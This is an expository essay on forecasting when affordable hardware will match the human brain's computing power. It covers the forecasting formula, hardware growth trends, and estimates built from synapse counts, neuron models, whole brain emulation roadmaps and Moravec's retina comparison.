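# Forecasts of brain-scale computing power and the routes that could sustain them

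## The forecast, its three inputs and the terms it uses

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when a computer of a given price will do as much computing as a human brain. Their procedure has changed little. They estimate how much computing the brain does, look up how much computing a dollar buys today, measure how fast that amount has been growing, and extend the growth to the year when the computer matches the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known forecasts of this kind. Some prominent estimates of the year fall in the 2040s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats both men's work as classic attempts to forecast advanced artificial intelligence from hardware.

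The usual unit is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the machine stores as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any elementary step of a program. No fixed ratio converts one unit to the other. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two ratings across many computers. The ratings rose together, with FLOP/s growing slightly more slowly than MIPS, but the ratio between them varied from machine to machine by at least a factor of a hundred.

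### From three numbers to a date

Let C be the brain requirement, the FLOP/s estimated to be enough to match or simulate one human brain in real time. Let P0 be the price-performance of hardware, in FLOP/s per dollar, in a starting year t0. Forecasters express the growth rate of price-performance either as a doubling time or as a decade time D, the number of years it takes to grow tenfold. A decade time is about 3.32 doubling times, because 2^3.32 ≈ 10.

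If growth is steady, a dollar in year t buys P0 × 10^((t − t0)/D) FLOP/s. A buyer with a budget of B dollars reaches the brain requirement when B times that quantity equals C. Solving for t gives the forecast:

t = t0 + D × log10(C / (B × P0))

Recent figures make this concrete. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, from a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 at about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits, so at 16-bit precision this is roughly 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The growth rate is 49% a year, which means a doubling time of a little over 1.7 years and a decade time of about 5.8. Now take a brain requirement of 10^16 FLOP/s, purely as a round number, and a budget of $1,000. The ratio inside the logarithm is about 114, its logarithm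 is 2.06, and the wait is just under 12 years, to late 2037. (These are peak specifications, and the price covers only the chip or its module, so a working machine would arrive later.)

If the brain requirement is ten times higher, the logarithm rises by one and the date moves by D, to 2043. This is why forecasters have worried little about the brain estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years, and concluded that "exact numbers are not necessary". Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the same point about errors of several orders of magnitude.

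The argument holds for errors of one or two powers of ten, but not for the full range of proposed estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom's table spans 28 powers of ten, from a coarse model of neuron populations to a simulation of single molecules. At their slower growth rate, covering that range would take 178 years.

An error in D, by contrast, changes the whole wait proportionally. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth runs from 36% to 66% a year, which spreads the example date from 2035 to 2041. The older trend for graphics chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* has a decade time of 8.17 years, which would put the date in late 2042. Choosing between these two credible growth records therefore shifts the date about as much as a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power.

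The budget is inside the same logarithm. Raising it from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by three decade times, or 17 years. In the example, this makes the logarithm negative, meaning that a million dollars of chips already passes the mark. Two forecasters who agree about brains and chips can still publish dates nearly two decades apart if one assumes a desktop computer and the other a laboratory's machine.

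All of this counts only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, and warned that processors would sit idle without them. This is a strong assumption. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take around 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current accelerator, a chip built to do many similar calculations at once, can handle the arithmetic but holds at most 288 gigabytes.

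### The brain in a few figures

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels along a fibre called the axon to synapses, the points where the cell meets other cells. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger the release of chemical messengers, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Modellers often summarise the size of that effect as one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. The most common estimates of the brain's computing power start from the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second.

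The standard figure for neurons is 86 billion, which replaced the earlier round figure of 100 billion in 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to only four male brains, a sample that puts the average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five female brains and got an average of about 67 billion. Goriely concluded that the data cannot narrow the average further than 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the forecast, because the range spans less than a factor of two, which amounts to little more than a year in the example above.

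The number of synapses is a bigger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith used a total of 10^14 to 10^15, based on textbook figures of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. That tenfold range shifts the forecast by a decade.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or some 400 kilocalories a day. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, contrasts this figure with the far larger energy use of artificial intelligence. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses 20 to 25% of its energy. Physicists can use the 20-watt figure to set an upper limit on how much computing the brain could do.

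### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the stalled clock

The most famous growth rate for computing hardware began as a line through five points. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits* recounts that he extended the line, a doubling every 12 months, to 65,000 components in 1975. Moore's paper, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, tied the prediction to falling unit cost. He expected the rate to hold for at least ten years and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", in a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. In 1975 he slowed the doubling to once every two years, as the Computer History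 Museum records in its biography of him, and people now call that version Moore's law.

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors. Their speed came from a companion rule, Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design* give the arithmetic. If a transistor's length, width, insulating layer and voltage are all reduced by a factor S, the current also falls by S, so power, which is voltage times current, falls by S². The area also falls by S², so each square millimetre gives off the same heat as before. The transistor also has less charge to move, and it switches S times faster. With S at 1.4, a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors in the same area, and they run 40% faster without giving off more heat.

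That scaling depends on lowering the voltage. If the dimensions shrink but the voltage stays the same, the current rises by a factor of S instead of falling, and heat per unit area rises by S³ when the chip runs as fast as its transistors allow. At S = 1.4, that is a factor of 2.7 in one generation.

Engineers ran into this problem in the mid-2000s. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), designers had difficulty taking the voltage below about 1 volt, and an insulating layer thinner than about seven atoms leaked significant current. A transistor also needs some minimum voltage to switch. Accounts differ by a year or two on the date. Clock frequencies levelled off around 2005 according to Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010), but stopped rising in 2007 according to The Shape of Code. The online notes *Dennard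 scaling* place the breakdown around 2006, with the first signs in a 2004 version of Intel's Pentium 4. Manufacturers went on shrinking transistors and used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

### Growth without faster processors

A halt in clock-speed growth does not by itself stop the forecast, since price-performance counts FLOP/s per dollar however the manufacturer obtains them. A scaling route is any way of raising price-performance or total computing power, and making a single processor faster is only one of them. The main question about the machine side of the forecast is whether the other routes can keep D from lengthening too much. Two arguments that they can were made before most of the evidence was available.

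Kurzweil argues from history. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and sorted them into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm in this account. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional computing, with circuits stacked instead of spread over a flat chip. His candidates included carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, optical computing and DNA computing.

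In a talk published by Edge, he explained why a new technology tends to be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Researchers can see the limit coming, which pushes them to develop a successor. Transistors, for example, were already used in radios when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes.

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. It assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Computing power then grows in proportion to its own size, which makes the growth exponential. When he lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, the growth rate itself rises, so D shrinks over time instead of staying constant as in the simple formula. His record shows this, with doublings every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and about every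 year by 2001. But the exponential follows directly from the assumptions, and the model has no term for a physical limit or for the possibility that no successor appears. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the historical record, which contains four handovers, all from a line of machines that Kurzweil chose knowing it had succeeded.

Sandberg and Bostrom make a more modest argument that needs no new kind of device. If miniaturisation stalls, they wrote, engineers can still raise performance through parallelism (running many processors at once). With large enough sales, prices will fall even if the processors get no better, and "a slower exponential growth of MIPS per dollar will continue".

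The step about prices is essential because parallelism alone enlarges the machine without improving price-performance. A thousand identical processors do a thousand times the work of one but also cost a thousand times as much, so price-performance improves only if each unit gets cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom thought there was room for prices to fall, because in 2008 only about 15% of humanity owned a computer. They also pointed to graphics chips, which gamers had paid to develop and scientists then adopted. They worried that consumers might come to prefer devices that save power over devices that compute more.

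The work must also divide well among many processors. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that brain emulation does. The brain itself is an encouraging example, since Kurzweil estimated that each connection performs only about 200 calculations a second and attributed the brain's power to its extreme parallelism. But the processors must exchange results, and Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the bandwidth of the links between processors the chief hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains.

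### What "brain-equivalent" can mean

The formula needs one value of C, and the right value depends on what the machine is supposed to do. Writers use "brain-equivalent" for at least three goals.

The loosest is to perform the same tasks. Only inputs and outputs count, so the machine may work quite unlike a brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is an old one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, an estimate of the brain's computing power is evidence of how much would be enough for a machine with the right software. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Producing the software can take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that takes about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

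Simulating the brain's parts is a different goal. Researchers build model neurons, connect them with model synapses and run the network, often inferring the wiring from statistics because nobody has mapped the real connections. Such a network can match the human brain in size without doing anything a person can do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the existing human-scale simulations as feasibility tests.

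Emulating one brain has the strictest requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a state x that produces outputs and changes in response to inputs I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). In their strict terms, a model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It is an emulation only if its own rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. They relax this in practice because a brain is probably chaotic and no copy would track it exactly; the copy need only behave within the range expected of the original. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

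Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a generic human brain, with the full range of human behaviour and learning, from emulating a particular person's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. Emulating a particular person also requires a detailed brain scan, which growth in FLOP/s per dollar does not provide. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons they identified in that piece when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field.

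## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain requirement is to multiply three numbers: how many parts the brain has, how often something happens at each part, and how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce what happens. Usually the parts are synapses and the events are arriving spikes, so that

C = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

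where FLOP without the "/s" is a number of operations and not a rate. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this kind, published between 1989 and 2017. They run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations a second, and most of the spread comes from different figures for synapses and firing rates. He points out that they stand or fall together, since all nine rest on the same idea of what to count.

In his own version, he counts signals because whatever happens inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the same signals as the cell when given the same input can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He makes separate estimates for spikes crossing synapses, the process that makes a neuron fire, learning, and other kinds of signal between cells.

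### How often spikes arrive

For the number of synapses, Carlsmith uses the textbook range of 10^14 to 10^15. The firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10. These averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them.

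Spikes use a lot of energy, so the brain's energy supply provides a check on estimates of how often neurons fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, allows an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Using assumptions that all understate the energy a spike needs, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second.

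The older forecasts used much higher rates. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he based a similar figure on a "reset time" of five milliseconds, the interval before a connection can act again. That interval sets the maximum rate, and Kurzweil applied it as if every connection always acted that fast. His 10^14 connections would need only 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and one calculation per spike.

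Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, in effect counting each bit as one operation. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. He meant this as an upper bound, for a machine that simulates every neuron individually. An average of 100 signals a second is far more than Lennie's energy figures allow, and lowering it to between 0.1 and 1 reduces the upper bound to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Bostrom's lower bound scales up from the retina, as Moravec's estimate does, and requires software that can simulate groups of 1,000 neurons efficiently.

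### What one spike costs

Carlsmith's low figure is a single operation for each spike at a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a program can reproduce with one addition. Most of the estimates he found for the information in a synapse's strength fall between a quarter of a bit and five bits, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

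The channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell close gradually, and the timing of this effect can influence when the cell fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for it. The release of chemical messengers is also partly random, although a program can probably imitate that with little computation. Carlsmith rounds up to a high figure of 100 FLOP per spike to leave room for things he may have missed. The synapses then need between 10^13 × 1 and 10^15 × 100 operations a second, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At the decade time of 5.8 years in the earlier example, that range of four powers of ten corresponds to 23 years.

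AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as the lines between them, and counted each spike as one step along a line. Supercomputer designers measure communication in the same unit, traversed edges per second. The project estimated that the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 of these, then multiplied by the ratio of FLOP/s to traversed edges per second that it had found in a small number of computers. This gave 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or roughly 500 FLOP per spike. The figure per spike reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in computers rather than anything measured in biology, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether the balance is similar in brains.

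### When a neuron fires

A model must also work out when each neuron spikes. This takes roughly as much computation as modelling the synapses, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. Programs usually update each neuron at every time step, often 1,000 times a second, whereas a synapse in Carlsmith's count needs computation only when a spike arrives, once a second or less.

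The computation needed to update a neuron depends on the neuron model. Artificial neural networks often use a rule that replaces negative totals with zero. This takes one operation, so updating 10^11 neurons every 10 milliseconds requires 10^13 FLOP/s. The computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised a two-equation model that reproduces many known firing patterns using 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. He estimated that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through different kinds of channel, requires 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

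Simple models have had mixed success at predicting real spikes. One integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, predicted about 82% of the spikes of an interneuron in a dish but only 60% of those of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex. Perfect prediction is too strict a standard, because a real neuron does not respond identically each time it receives the same input. A two-compartment model matched 50% of a pyramidal cell's spikes, or 72% after adjusting for the cell's own variability. Nobody knows what percentage would be good enough, because the function of the spikes in most circuits is unknown. Carlsmith guesses that a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron would be more than enough, and he uses its 10^17 FLOP/s as his high figure.

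### Dendrites and the deep-network experiment

These models treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branches that extend from the cell body. Dendrites pass these signals along, but they also contain their own ion channels and can produce local spikes. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

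Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to think that dendrites add little to the computation a neuron requires. Much of their work consists of adding up the inputs on one branch and passing the sum through a nonlinear function, one whose output is not proportional to its input. Because the branches form a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these functions than it has inputs. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs and pass their results to the cell body, the total is 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total is only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

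But that comparison assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas in Carlsmith's main count it adds an input only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 synapses and one spike per second at each, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, so the additions take about one FLOP per millisecond. If the program still has to evaluate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the branches account for most of the computation, and Carlsmith acknowledges that they could multiply the required computation by 100 or 1,000. He answers that most published models use fewer branches and that a program might not need to evaluate them so often.

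The best-known evidence for a much higher computing requirement comes from a study by Beniaguev and colleagues, first released as a preprint in 2019, revised in 2020 and published in 2021. They fed random inputs to 1,278 synapses on a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond. According to Carlsmith's account of the 2020 version, a good fit required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage and scored 0.99 on a measure of spike prediction where 1 is perfect.

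When they then removed the currents through NMDA receptors, channels that respond to both voltage and a chemical messenger, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This comparison traces the difficulty to one known mechanism rather than to the general complexity of the cell model.

Carlsmith calculated the computation needed to run the large network. Its first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million. The total rounds up to 10 million steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

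That multiplication treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. If only the remaining 17 billion or so needed networks of this size, the total would be about 3 × 10^20, still thousands of times higher than Carlsmith's top figure. The mix of cell types therefore does not explain the gap.

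The size of the network is more open to challenge. Beniaguev and colleagues described it as an upper bound and thought a smaller network might be enough. They also required it to match both the voltage and the timing of individual spikes very closely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Other researchers have used much simpler models. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variance in a detailed pyramidal cell model with a two-layer network. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues used inputs resembling those in a living brain and predicted a cell model's voltage with over 90% accuracy using one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree. The three groups used different cell models, inputs and measures of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the size needed depends heavily on what the network has to reproduce.

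Predicting a neuron's behaviour may also take more computation than the neuron can usefully perform. A supercomputer may be needed to predict a hurricane, as Carlsmith remarks, but a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a living pyramidal neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that point models leave out something important. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

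### Learning and other signals

In the count so far the synaptic weights never change. Learning changes them, and neuroscientists have no agreed account of how. Carlsmith estimated the cost of several candidates:

- Under Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two cells it connects. This takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, about doubles the cost of running the network, since every pass forward needs a pass backward.
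- A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories avoid overwriting old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain figure is 2 to 30 times the cost of a one-variable synapse.

More elaborate gradient methods would require far more computation, but he had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them. Slow physical changes add very little, since adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many of the synapses, over two weeks. He therefore allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same upper limit as for transmission. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed with basing the estimate on synapses, suggesting that the brain may also tune its ion channels. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, so if Kording is right, the estimate is too low.

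Carlsmith also asks whether other kinds of signal add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning. Neuropeptides, larger messenger molecules that spread between cells, travel slowly and reach whole groups of neurons, and a cell may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computation to model. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neurons' electric fields shift a neighbour's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting cell needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

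Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, fit this pattern less well because they work in a fraction of a millisecond and pass current continuously. A program might have to update each one every millisecond, in which case they would account for most of the computation unless they are about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith sets them aside mainly because the specialists he consulted regard them as minor, and he admits that his choice of specialists may have favoured low estimates.

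His final range for the whole mechanism is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He explains in a note that he began with one FLOP per spike and then checked that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover the complications he knew about. The range is therefore best read as a simple model plus a safety margin, rather than as matching results from independent estimates of transmission, firing and learning.

### Where the larger numbers come from

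Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap also multiplies parts, updates and operations, but for a series of increasingly detailed models. Four of its levels of detail cover most of the debate.

| Level | What the model tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 1 | 10^15 |
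| Spiking network | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^16 compartments × 100 substances | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 |

As Carlsmith noticed, the factors in the second row do not multiply to the printed figure. Their product is 10^19, ten times that figure, if they apply to every synapse, and 10^15 if they apply only to the neurons.

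The electrophysiology row also has a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^3 FLOP per millisecond per compartment, which comes to 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain. They reach 10^22 by applying the per-millisecond figure to each of 10,000 time steps. In an appendix they estimate that 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron would need only 1.2 × 10^18, but there they treat Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP as enough to simulate a whole second when it covers one millisecond. Correcting this raises the appendix figure to 1.2 × 10^21, so both calculations give about 10^21 for this level.

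These corrections make it easier to see where the estimates differ. Assuming 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, multiplies this by 1,000, to 10^18. Replacing each synapse's simple update with a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment multiplies it by roughly another 1,000, to 10^21. Tracking a hundred substances in ten times as many compartments, with ten times as many updates, accounts for the remaining factor of 10,000, which brings the total to 10^25.

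The first of these jumps concerns programming as much as biology. If a synapse's state changes predictably between spikes, for example by fading at a fixed rate, a program can wait until the next spike arrives to calculate it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this shortcut in their own review of simulation software. One formula they reproduce for computing load counts each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike passes through it. With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike a second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the neuron and synapse terms each come to 10^15 events a second. This formula supports Carlsmith's way of counting better than it supports the roadmap's table. However, the shortcut fails if the synapse responds continuously to the voltage and calcium around it, as it does in many realistic models.

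Whether an estimate needs to include compartments and molecules depends on the biology and on the goal, since the roadmap's emulations may need more detail than a machine that only has to perform the brain's tasks. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range over which the roadmap's printed estimates span seven powers of ten. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to represent the states or positions of protein complexes. Carlsmith cautions that people who attend a brain emulation workshop are not a neutral sample.

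### Counting molecules, and counting transistors

A few authors have counted still smaller parts. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that each protein in the brain might qualify as a processor. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 10^23 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith gives it as 10^21 calculations a second. The physicist Jack Tuszynski counted the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 8 × 10^19 bits switching on a nanosecond scale, for a total of 10^28, but Carlsmith again gives 10^21.

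Both men assume that when a molecule changes state, it computes something the brain uses. Most molecular changes keep a cell alive, and a model can omit them unless they alter the signals the cell sends. Without evidence that they do, the figures describe how much is happening in the brain but are of little use for estimating how much of it a computer would have to reproduce.

The same objection applies, less severely, to counts of synapses. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to a V100, a graphics chip from 2017, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. Synapse counts could overshoot in the same way if groups of neurons work as single units. There is some evidence for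 such grouping from an analysis in which the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions. Carlsmith considers this the most promising route to a lower estimate, but he did not have time to pursue it.

### The 2025 review

In 2025, seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a simplified mouse brain would need around 10^14 FLOP/s. This can be roughly compared with the older human estimates, because the roadmap gives the mouse 0.1% as many synapses as a human. If computing power and memory rise in proportion to synapses, a human brain at the same level of simplification would need about 10^17 FLOP/s and one to two petabytes of memory. The computing figure is at the top of Carlsmith's range and is a tenth of the printed figure for the roadmap's spiking network. This agreement covers only simplified models,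 and Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once) among the features whose importance remains poorly understood.

They propose experiments on animals small enough to measure thoroughly. Researchers would record the activity, wiring and molecular make-up of the same individual worm, larval zebrafish or fruit fly, build a model from the data, and learn which details the model needs to behave like the animal. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is hard to model. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but in 2020 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does. Models built from the wiring diagram can now reproduce specific behaviours. Researchers still lack data on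 how each neuron responds to its inputs, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle than computing power. They need the same kind of data to choose between estimates of 10^15 and 10^21 for the human brain.

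## Estimates from comparable machine tasks and from energy limits

Counting synapses is useful only if the forecaster knows which parts of the brain matter. Other methods are meant to avoid this problem. Some take a task that both a part of the brain and a computer program can do, measure the computing power the program uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. Others estimate how much computing the brain's energy supply, or the speed at which it moves information, could support.

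### Moravec's retina

The best-known comparison uses the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one carries a signal about a small patch of the image, indicating a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (movement). A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. So

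10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10^8 MIPS, or roughly 10^14 operations per second.

That is 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

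Hans Moravec checked his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case the estimate implied a close match.

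This is weak support, because there is no independent evidence that the efficiency was 1/30. If Kasparov's efficiency was 1/1,000, the same match implies a brain of 3 billion MIPS. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, so the fraction of the brain's power that a person can use on unnatural tasks must vary enormously.

### Scaling from the retina to the brain

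The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, so it depends on the size of the retina. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar, cited earlier on synaptic timing, gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. With those dimensions, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 4 × 10^12.

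Volume is also only one possible basis for scaling, and Carlsmith collected others. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has perhaps 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Multiplying the same 10^9 operations for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

This choice changed Moravec's own estimate tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12. In the 1980s, he did the retina calculation for his book *Mind Children*, scaled it by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled the same retina figure by volume and got 10^14. He switched because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that evolution could have divided the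 same tissue into more and smaller neurons without using more energy or materials, so the amount of tissue is a better guide than the number of cells. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons.

### Whether the program does the retina's job

Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot vision figures to be accurate. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It adapts to different levels of light, compensates for the delay in its own signals when an object moves, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Ten images a second may also be too slow. People cannot tell separate frames apart above that rate, but can still notice flicker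 at up to about 50 flashes a second.

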